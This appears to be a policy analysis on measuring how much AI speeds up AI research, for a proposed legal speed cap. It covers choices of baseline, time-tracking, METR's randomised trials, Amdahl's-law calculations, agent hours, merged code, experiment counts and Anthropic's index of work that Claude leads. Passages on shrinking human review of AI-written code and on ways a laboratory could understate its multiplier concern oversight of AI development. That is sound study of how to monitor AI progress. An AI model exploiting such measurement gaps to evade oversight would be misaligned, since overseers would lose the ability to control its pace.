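In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), they changed much of the method and renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". They also found that the old forecast had overstated the speedup from AI that could not yet do all the coding, partly because of a bug. In predicting when AI would do all the coding, the old forecast had also ignored experiment compute and had not properly accounted for ideas getting harder to find. Correcting these errors, along with other changes, made the median date for full coding automation about three to five years later. The new milestones compare an AI with the people at a present-day company and no longer require it to be 30 times faster than them, so the 5x and 25x values do not carry over.

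Later updates moved some of the dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to base its forecasts mainly on coding uplift, a task speedup that Kokotajlo put at 2x. The group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the *AI 2027* scenario began. That was one reason uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, by the group's own grading as quoted on the blog Second Thoughts. A forecast of a multiplier can therefore be wrong because its starting value was wrong. In November the AI Futures Project published another update, whose title gives 2027 as the expected year of the intelligence explosion.

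### Choosing the baseline

The multiplier for a given pace of research depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a laboratory's models would improve on some test by 10 points a year if its researchers had no AI, 11 with the AI of 2024, 16 with the laboratory's previous model and 20 with its current one. The current model's speedup is then 2x relative to no AI, about 1.8x relative to the AI of 2024 and 1.25x relative to the previous model.

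The multiplier is 2x compared with using no AI. This baseline best fits the purpose of a speed cap because it counts all the help that AI gives. But it is hard to define, since "no AI" could rule out autocomplete and other tools that researchers used long before chatbots.

The multiplier is about 1.8x against the AI of 2024. Using a fixed year gives every later measurement the same clear boundary, but it leaves out whatever help AI already gave in that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 2024, while Greenblatt has used both 2020 and January 2023, so their figures are not exactly comparable even where their other definitions agree.

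Against the previous model, the multiplier is only 1.25x. This comparison helps a laboratory decide whether to let a new model into its research, but it is a poor basis for a cap. A laboratory could roughly triple its pace over six models, each making research 1.2x faster than the last, without ever reporting more than 1.2x. The comparison also makes it easy to blame the wrong model. Anthropic argued that if AI had made Mythos improve faster than expected, earlier models would be responsible, so the speedup would not count against Mythos. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker AI speeds up research a lot, stronger AI should speed it up more.

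The historical trend is the easiest baseline to calculate from published test scores. If the laboratory averaged 12.5 points a year over the past three years, its multiplier against the trend is 1.6x. The trend is too high a baseline here because AI already contributed to it. The AI Futures Project used the present pace to approximate what people alone would achieve, but dropped this approximation in August 2026 because it was "increasingly false". The trend can also be too low a baseline, because a laboratory that doubles its staff and experiment compute will beat its trend without any help from AI.

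Inspectors have fewer chances each year to observe work without AI. METR (2026) paid software developers $50 an hour to do some of their own tasks without AI. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work that way. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The study was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI helps most, which would bias its estimate of the speedup downwards.

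Having a laboratory work without AI for a month would probably exaggerate the speedup. Its researchers would be out of practice and would have to maintain code that AI had written and nobody had read closely, so they would probably work more slowly than a laboratory that had never used AI. A baseline of people who have had time to adapt is fairer, but no such laboratory exists to observe. At very high speeds the comparison may fail altogether. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that AI will eventually make discoveries that people never could, and the multiplier for those would be infinite.

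### What caused the speedup, and whose it is

A speed cap covers only the acceleration that AI causes, so a laboratory's total acceleration can be much larger than its multiplier. Kwa gives an example based on Greenblatt's formula. If a laboratory's compute grew eightfold in two years while AI made its researchers 3.5 times faster, research would be moving 5.1 times as fast, but a 2x cap would allow this because AI's contribution would be only about 2x.

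Separating the causes also requires a consistent baseline. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace doubled in a year and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, which is a 1.8x speedup. But Anthropic was already using AI when that year began. If AI was making its research 1.2x faster then (a hypothetical figure), the speedup compared with using no AI would be about 2.2x. Anthropic would then be under a 2x cap measured from the start of that year, but over a 2x cap measured against no AI.

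More compute can also raise the multiplier itself, because AI uses large amounts of compute better than people do. Kokotajlo and Lifland found a similar problem with staff. If a company with highly capable AI dismissed researchers it no longer needed, the imaginary company without AI would have fewer people, and the multiplier would rise sharply although the AI had not changed. They therefore gave every company the same imaginary baseline, with staff and compute growing on past trends, and called this the "least bad" solution they had found. It works well for comparing AI systems, but the multiplier no longer describes the pace of any particular company.

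The multiplier for one laboratory also differs from the multiplier for the whole field, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose half of a laboratory's progress comes from its own research and half from ideas published elsewhere, and AI has doubled the pace of both. If only this laboratory stopped using AI, it would keep three quarters of its pace, so its multiplier is 1.33x. If every laboratory stopped, its pace would halve, so the multiplier is 2x. A field-wide average can also hide one company that is far ahead, especially if it uses unreleased models. The AI Futures Project now estimates uplift separately for public and internal AI.

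### A draft definition

A rule for individual laboratories could use the following wording:

> A laboratory's research speedup multiplier for a quarter is the time it would have needed to make that quarter's progress without AI assistance, divided by three months. Progress means improvement in its best models, released or not, on a fixed set of tests. "Without AI assistance" means nobody at the laboratory uses AI newer than January 2023 to choose, design, carry out or interpret research. In this hypothetical case, the laboratory has the same compute, the research staff it would have had if it had kept hiring at its earlier rate, and time to adapt. It may still use newer AI as the subject of experiments and, in ways already established when the quarter began, to generate training data and grade answers. Other laboratories carry on as before. The laboratory must also report the same multiplier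 for software progress alone.

This measures overall AI progress, which is what a speed cap is meant to slow. The software figure guards against a laboratory lowering its overall multiplier by buying more chips, without using AI any less. For example, if AI makes software progress 3x faster and software accounts for two thirds of normal progress, the overall multiplier is about 2.3x. If the laboratory bought enough chips for compute growth to account for half of normal progress, the multiplier would fall to 2x.

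The wording leaves several things open:

- It does not name the tests. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, further progress no longer shows, so someone has to replace the tests without breaking the comparison.
- A quarter may pass without a new model. A longer period would give steadier figures but delay the discovery of a breach.
- An established way of generating training data could grow a hundredfold and still not count as assistance. A limit on its scale would help, but would be hard to set.
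- It doesn't limit how much a laboratory may spend on running its AI assistants. Greenblatt's earlier definition allowed a budget equal to total salaries, which makes AI systems easier to compare but may understate what a richer laboratory gets from them.
- Laboratories also use AI for safety research, which may improve models as well. The wording counts any such improvement towards the multiplier.
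- It ignores AI assistance at other laboratories, so several laboratories could each keep to the cap while the field as a whole moved faster than the cap was meant to allow.

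## Estimating the speedup from researchers' time

A speed cap requires an estimate of how much longer the same research would have taken without AI. The most direct evidence is how researchers spend their time. An inspector records how they divide their working hours among kinds of task, measures how much time AI saves on each, and combines the two into a labour speedup. Estimating how much that labour speedup accelerates AI progress is a separate step.

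### Recording how researchers divide their time

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that follows what is on researchers' screens and uses AI to sort it into categories. Eight of the categories cover the research itself: writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, reading papers, designing systems, attending meetings and setting up tools. Another three cover work with AI: giving it instructions, reviewing its output and fixing its mistakes. A laboratory would report the mean and median share of time spent in each category and track how they change.

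The proposal aims to show how much research AI has taken over and how much time people spend checking it. To estimate a speedup, an inspector should use the mean share of time spent on each task, because medians need not add up to 100%. The inspector should also count time spent directing and checking AI as time spent on the task the AI was doing. For example, if researchers at an invented laboratory spend 3% of their time writing code by hand and 9% telling AI what code to write and checking it, coding takes 12% of their time. An inspector who counted only the 3% would greatly overestimate the time AI had saved.

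The software shows only how researchers work now, but the calculation also requires an estimate of how they would divide their time without AI. Old calendars and timesheets may help, or a laboratory can ask long-serving staff. In his estimate for Anthropic, Kwa assumed that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Suppose the invented laboratory has good records from 2022, and they show that coding took 40%. Even good records can mislead, because if a company's priorities have changed since then, its staff would spend their time differently even without AI.

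Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate the proposal as moderately feasible. Someone has to write the software, though AI should make this easier over time. The software would miss work away from the screen, such as thinking about a problem on the way home, and would count an hour of hard concentration the same as an hour of routine typing.

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) have already done something similar by hand. For a trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, they labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds, using 27 detailed categories. They could use only 84 of those hours, because they discarded recordings that were broken, showed people breaking the trial's rules, or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the person had reported. A laboratory should expect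 to lose some of its data in the same way.

Software that records researchers' screens will also capture private messages and complaints about managers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect employees to worry about privacy, and point out that detailed figures could reveal a company's research priorities to competitors. A laboratory could sort the recordings into categories on each researcher's computer, delete them the same day and give inspectors only team totals. But then inspectors could not check the sorting, so some volunteers would have to let an outsider compare their recordings with the software's categories. Managers should not see individual records, since people who think their boss is counting their hours will change how they work.

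### Measuring the time saved

The best way to measure a task speedup is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks people do with AI. If people choose, they use AI mainly where it helps most, so comparing tasks done with and without AI overstates the speedup.

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, they could not make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or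 writing longer code.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, 39% for economists and 38% for machine learning researchers. The developers thought AI made them about 1.25x as fast, but they were actually working at 0.84x their normal speed, so an estimate based on their impressions would have been about 50% too high.

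The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take were fairly accurate, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. AI did not help partly because they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, far better than the AI did.

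Those conditions are not typical of AI research, where people often write short new programs for a single experiment. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects. Kwa attributes part of the gap between the developers' perceived and measured speed to their inexperience with AI, an explanation that would not apply to staff at an AI company.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, or task speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include a possible slowdown.

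METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how large the speedup is, because many developers refused to work without AI or chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. Others left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it easier to refuse.

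Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a speedup of 2.2x. If he withholds the last two, the measured speedup is 1.25x. METR thinks the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but expects it to get worse as AI improves.

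METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials with higher pay, or giving everyone a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would want to join. An AI laboratory could recruit more easily because it can make a few days of the trial part of the job. Staff who resent working without AI might still do so slowly, which would make the speedup from AI look larger than it is.

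Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of AI assistance on AI research tasks. The closest is a pilot described in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), in which three teams of four applied AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce a research paper with any AI tools they liked. They found AI useful for reviewing the literature, refining ideas and carrying out plans they had already specified, but had trouble checking its output and pulling it together before the deadline. Every team had AI, so the pilot can't be used to estimate a speedup. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose trials that compare people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Finding enough experts for such trials is expensive, and results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ.

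A laboratory could still spare the time for its own trial. Suppose it has 200 coding tasks that each take eight hours by hand or 1.6 hours with AI, and randomly assigns 100 of them to be done without AI. Those 100 tasks would take 640 more hours than they would with AI, or about four months of one researcher's time. METR's first trial used a similar number of tasks and measured the effect to within roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. Research tasks probably vary more than software fixes, but a trial this size should be able to distinguish a 5x speedup from a 2x one.

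Another method uses the records of AI coding tools. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The analysis compared this estimate with the time staff spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message.

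The time savings ranged from about 1.5x for one person to 13x for another. METR treats these as soft upper limits on how much more productive the staff became. The AI model's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of 34 estimates made by people, and most of the errors were overestimates. This method is much cheaper than a trial and doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but it depends on an AI model's guess of how long the work would have taken without AI.

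### Combining the two figures

Suppose a trial shows that AI makes coding 5x faster at the invented laboratory and has no effect on anything else. The standard formula for turning this into a labour speedup is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

labour speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of time that a task took without AI, and k is its task speedup. At the laboratory, s is 0.4 and k is 5, so the labour speedup is 1/(0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.47x.

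In a 40-hour week without AI, a researcher at this laboratory spent 16 hours coding and 24 on other work. AI cuts the coding to 3.2 hours, so the same work now takes 27.2 hours, a speedup of 40/27.2 = 1.47. If AI speeds up several kinds of task, the inspector divides the hours for each by its speedup before adding them up.

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the labour speedup. If coding took no time at all, the other 24 hours would remain and the speedup would be 1.67x. Making all the other work just 1.2x faster, with coding still at 5x, would give 1.72x. Claims about very fast coding therefore matter less than they seem, and an inspector should carefully examine small gains in planning, analysis and meetings.

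The laboratory's result also depends more on the 40% of researchers' time spent coding than on the 5x coding speedup. If the coding speedup were between 3x and 10x, the labour speedup would be between 1.36x and 1.56x. If coding had taken between 30% and 50% of researchers' time, the labour speedup would be between 1.32x and 1.67x. Good records of how researchers spent their time before AI may therefore improve the estimate more than a very precise trial of the coding speedup.

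An inspector can easily put the wrong share into the formula. With AI, coding takes 3.2 of 27.2 hours, or about 12%, which is the share the time-tracking software shows today. An inspector who uses it for s gets a speedup of 1/(0.882 + 0.024), or about 1.10x. This is far too low because it counts AI's help twice. AI has already reduced the share of time spent coding, and the formula divides that reduced share by five again.

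Shares of time recorded with AI need a different formula, (1 − s) + s × k. For the laboratory this gives 0.882 + 0.118 × 5, or 1.47x, the same as before. Using the wrong share can cause a large error even for a small task. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculates that a 5x speedup on a task that takes 10% of a person's time raises output by 8.7% if the 10% was the share before AI, but by 40% if it is the share with AI. In an example from METR's transcript analysis, a researcher codes with AI for four hours a day and sits in meetings for the other four. A 4x speedup on the coding makes her 2.5x faster overall, but it would make her only 1.6x faster if coding had taken four hours before AI.

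Both formulas assume that researchers keep doing different kinds of work in the same proportions. When coding becomes cheap, people may write more code in place of other work, for example by testing an idea that they would once have argued about in a meeting. Cunningham, an economist at METR, shows that the labour speedup then lies somewhere between Amdahl's figure and the full task speedup. The share of time that coding takes with AI helps to locate it. For a laboratory where coding took 40% of the time and became 5x faster, his formula gives:

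| Coding's share of time with AI | Labour speedup |
|---|---|
| 12% | 1.47x |
| 23% | 1.65x |
| 40% | 1.90x |
| 77% | 2.60x |

The invented laboratory is in the first row. Kwa suggests measuring time shares at Anthropic because they would show how far extra code can replace other kinds of research work. The higher rows depend on researchers spending their time where it is most useful. Cunningham warns that a single formula of this kind becomes less reliable when the time savings are large.

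### What the hours leave out

People may use AI to do better work in the same time. For example, a researcher may run three extra checks on an experiment, and a timesheet wouldn't record that gain. AI can also make work worse, and someone else may have to find the bug weeks later. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their work, including how much testing and documentation they added, differed with and without AI. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues reduced this problem by counting the time developers spent revising their code after other people reviewed it. A laboratory could also ask reviewers to grade work without knowing whether AI had helped.

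Reviewing AI's work takes time from people other than the person who used the AI. Suppose faster coding leads each researcher at the laboratory to spend two more hours a week checking colleagues' code. The week's work then takes 29.2 hours instead of 27.2, and the labour speedup falls from 1.47x to 1.37x. A trial that timed only the author of the code would not measure this extra time.

Agents that run overnight are hard to count. A researcher may spend ten minutes giving instructions in the evening and find a day's work finished in the morning. METR's transcript analysis counts those ten minutes and all the useful output, so the time saving it calculates can be huge. Its highest figure came from a person who kept more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between one and one and a half. Epoch AI estimated that on 8.2% of working days in the second quarter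 of 2026, people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each produced what would have taken at least 24 hours by hand.

Such output can be a real gain, and METR's first trial may have understated what AI could do because it timed tasks one by one. But extra agents may do less valuable work. An overnight run can also bring an experiment forward by a day without saving anyone working time, so a laboratory should record when results arrive as well as how long people worked.

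AI also makes some tasks worth doing for the first time. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people used to do, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. In its example, an engineer spends a day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so she writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33x. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5x. The increase in value lies between the two.

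The range widens quickly with larger speedups. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one now, the speedup is 1.67x on the old tasks and 3x on the new ones, and under METR's assumptions about what the engineer values, her work is worth 2.24x as much. This ordering follows from the model in Cunningham and Whitfill's *Formal Uplift* (2026). The ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, and the developers in METR's first trial did not know this. Even so, Amdahl's formula is usually a cautious estimate when it uses shares of time from before AI, because it then gives the speedup on the old tasks.

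Low-value new tasks were common in METR's own transcripts. Without AI, one staff member would not have done three and a half of eight sampled pull requests, and these made up about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speedup of 3x but an increase in value of only 1.4x to 2x.

### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

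An inspector can check the time shares against the speedup. At the invented laboratory, coding should take about 12% of researchers' time with AI. If the software showed 30%, then either coding was only about 1.6x faster instead of 5x, or researchers were writing a lot of code they would not have written before. The inspector would have to find out which, because the labour speedup would be 1.17x in the first case and could be well above 1.47x in the second.

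A labour speedup above the ceiling also needs an explanation. If coding took 40% of researchers' time and AI helps with nothing else, a claimed 2x speedup is possible only if extra code has replaced other kinds of work. The laboratory should be able to name the work that researchers stopped doing.

Times recalled from memory are weak evidence, particularly when the people who used AI also estimate how long the work would have taken without it. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that AI cut the effort of reproducing published computing results by a factor of four to six. Its authors estimated the time without AI from memory of similar work, and they say this is not a measured speedup.

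Averaging the speedups on individual tasks can overstate the overall speedup, even when each is measured correctly. Suppose AI cuts one ten-hour task to an hour and makes no difference to another ten-hour task. The speedups are 10x and 1x, which average 5.5x, but the total time fell from 20 hours to 11, a speedup of about 1.8x. An inspector should ask for total hours with and without AI, not an average of the speedups.

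In a trial, the number of tasks that people abandon should be about the same with and without AI. If people mostly abandon tasks they have to do without AI, the ones they finish without it are probably easier to do by hand, and the trial will understate the speedup.

Comparing methods can also show which one is wrong. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had helped them more than it had. Several of the staff in the transcript analysis estimated their own speedup, and all of them gave lower figures than the method did. If people tend to overestimate their speedup, an AI model's even higher estimate is especially suspect.

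## Estimating the speedup from experiments, code and other output

A laboratory can also count what its researchers and AI agents produce. Its computers already log how long agents run, how much code people merge into the shared codebase, how many experiments finish and which of them improve a model. These figures are much easier to collect than recordings of researchers' screens or results from a randomised trial, and companies have begun to publish some of them.

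None of the published figures is a research speedup multiplier, because they compare one date with another and so include the effects of more staff and more compute. Most of them also measure what goes into research, and much of that never becomes progress.

Agent hours and spending are the measures furthest from progress, because they capture only effort. Merged code and experiments measure activity, and the share of work that AI leads shows who did the work. The improvements a laboratory adopts in its models come closest to measuring progress itself. Growth tends to be smaller in the measures closer to results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that one software company's monthly spending on Anthropic's Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while the number of code changes per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

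### Agent hours and spending

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of an agent's running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. By August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

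This doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers get 4.1 times as much done. An agent may finish a day's human work in an hour, or spend all night on a problem and fail. If a researcher sets five agents to the same task and keeps the best result, the count includes all five. The ratio also depends on chip speed. If the same agents did the same work twice as fast, the 3.1 would fall to about 1.6, even though researchers would get their results sooner.

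OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. Those interventions take researchers' time, so an inspector should check the time records for them before assuming that the agents' work took no human time.

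Companies' agent counts are hard to compare. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If they ran around the clock, they would complete 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per person at work, that would imply about 29,000 people, far more than the thousands that leading companies employ. Either Anthropic uses agents much more heavily than OpenAI or the two companies count them differently, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

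Agent use can also grow because running agents gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a November 2026 estimate, based partly on chip sales, that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Merged code

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer on their own. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, but calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

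AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same job, and some of the code is for projects nobody would otherwise have started. Even very useful code may have little to do with AI research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes help customers but do little to make the next model more capable.

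Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, but the company estimated a much smaller speedup in its research overall. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the confidential version was just below 2x, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2x. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. In November, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised another company report within weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

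He and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters, using one company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09x increase. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes people who made none, rose 2.31x. The company's total output rose 3.1x, partly because more people were making pull requests.

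To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is 1.46x by April 2026, well below the 2.09x that a simple before-and-after comparison gives. Only about 12% of the extra output came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of about 1.14x and 1.18x, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

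The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues point out that these checks cannot measure how much the added code achieves. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it put no limit on AI spending. The gain was large in code started since 2022 and small, perhaps zero, in older code. A laboratory with a lot of old training code might therefore gain less than its newer projects suggest.

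As coding sped up at this company, the load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to about 84%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, though problems from harder-to-maintain code might not show up for years.

Human review has also weakened in AI research software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers open-source projects at 224 organisations. By the end of the study period, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI. People reviewed about 80% of the others throughout, but the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people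 account for it. A person had usually reviewed a change merged in 2024, so an inspector who compares merged code across several years should ask who approved it.

### Experiments and the compute they need

Experiment counts measure research progress more directly than code output does, because researchers learn from experiments which ideas work. OpenAI reports that its number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began tracking this in January 2025. It adds that its compute also grew significantly in that time, which could have raised the number without any help from AI.

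Compute also limits how far AI can raise the number of experiments a laboratory runs. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 100 average-sized experiments a month. If its researchers could prepare only 60 by hand, AI that makes them twice as fast lets them prepare 120. The laboratory can run only 100 of these, which is 1.67 times as many as before. If the researchers could already prepare 100 by hand, faster coding adds no experiments, because the chips are fully used.

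The laboratory can run more than 100 experiments a month by making them smaller. At 500 chip-hours each, it could run 200. But it would learn twice as much only if the small experiments predict what will happen in a large model. Some improvements work only at large scale, and others work in small models but fail in large ones.

AI may also reduce the computing time each experiment needs. If it rewrites the training code so that the same experiment takes half the chip-hours, the laboratory can run 200 full experiments on its existing chips instead of 100. A speed cap should count this gain. Reducing waste can bring a similar gain. Suppose bugs ruin 20 of the 100 experiments, and AI finds half of those bugs before the runs start. The laboratory then gets 90 useful results instead of 80, or 1.125 times as many, although it still runs 100 experiments.

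Choosing better experiments would help as well. If 15 of every 100 ideas work instead of 10, the laboratory finds improvements 1.5 times as fast without running more experiments. There is little sign so far that AI does this. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and tested whether its models could pick a better next step. Its best model did so 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. But when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

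Agents also take compute away from experiments. If the laboratory gives them 15% of its chips, it can run only 85 average experiments instead of 100. The agents then have to make each experiment about 1.18 times as valuable to make up for the loss.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that laboratories find a use for nearly all of their compute. On August 7 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because the model might help people break into computer systems. In the following week researchers used 59% less compute for reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models. They used 17% more for reinforcement learning on other models, which made up for about 85% of the loss. An inspector who counted only the experiments on Astra would have reported a steep fall in research, although most of it had moved to other models. Researchers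 filled the free chips within days, so a shortage of ideas was probably not limiting their work. In June Anthropic also reported having far more new ideas and projects than it could pursue.

An inspector needs to know how many experiments the researchers could have prepared without AI, because dividing the growth in experiments by the growth in compute can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the laboratory's compute grows 2.6-fold and its researchers, with AI, run 260 experiments a month instead of 100. The division gives 1, which suggests that AI had no effect. But if the researchers could have prepared only 130 by hand, AI has doubled the number of experiments. Without AI, the rest of the new compute would have gone into larger experiments or stood idle.

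### The share of work that AI leads

In a September 2026 post by Favaro and Wright, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% that Chan and colleagues cite for August is the share of work at AL4. Mint reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

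Converting a share into a speedup requires knowing how long the work would have taken people. If the 26% consists of many small jobs that would have taken 5% of researchers' time, handing them to AI makes researchers at most 1.05x faster. If it consists of the longest jobs, which would have taken 60% of their time, the limit is 2.5x. The share can also rise while the pace stays the same. If a researcher stops directing an agent closely and only checks its final result, the work moves from AL3 to AL4, but it may finish on the same day. The share can never exceed 100%, but the pace could keep rising after AI led all the work.

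Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. An outsider could reduce that risk by having people rate a random sample of the same records. Anthropic should also rate old records again whenever it changes the rating model, since a model that gives higher ratings would raise the share even if the work had not changed.

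The index is more useful for a rule about human control than for a speed cap. If a law required people to direct certain kinds of research, an inspector could look at the share of that work at AL4 and check whether anyone had supervised it.

### Finished results

AI can increase coding activity much more than it increases finished work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, or 2.8x, but software releases by only 30%, or 1.3x, and downloads did not rise to match. An inspector who measured the speedup by activity could have got more than twice the figure suggested by releases. The study covers software in general, so the gap may be different in AI research.

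Some results come from tests with a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

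These figures are useful for comparing models, because every model starts from the same code. They don't measure speedups of research, or even of real training. They depend on how much the starting code can be improved, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speedups. A laboratory's main training code would leave much less room for improvement, because engineers have already spent years making it efficient. The task also comes with a goal and a scoring method, and choosing these is a large part of the work in real research.

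The same limits apply to Anthropic's experiment in which agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, costing about $18,000. These results don't show that the agents were about four times as good, because the score cannot go above 100% and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

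The most relevant result is an improvement that a laboratory adopts in training its next main model. An inspector should estimate the combined effect of these improvements instead of counting them, since ten that each make training 2% more efficient have about the same effect as one that makes it 22% more efficient. This measure lags, because an idea that works in March may not reach a main training run until autumn. The test scores of finished models measure progress more directly, but they also rise with extra compute.

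### What a laboratory should record

To support a speed cap, a laboratory should record every experiment, including failures, along with the compute it used, whether it succeeded and how long it took from the first written proposal to a result. Time to a result would capture gains that don't show up in the number of experiments. For example, several OpenAI teams have seen fewer researchers come to sessions for fixing broken experiments, and one has stopped holding them. Those researchers may no longer have to wait for help.

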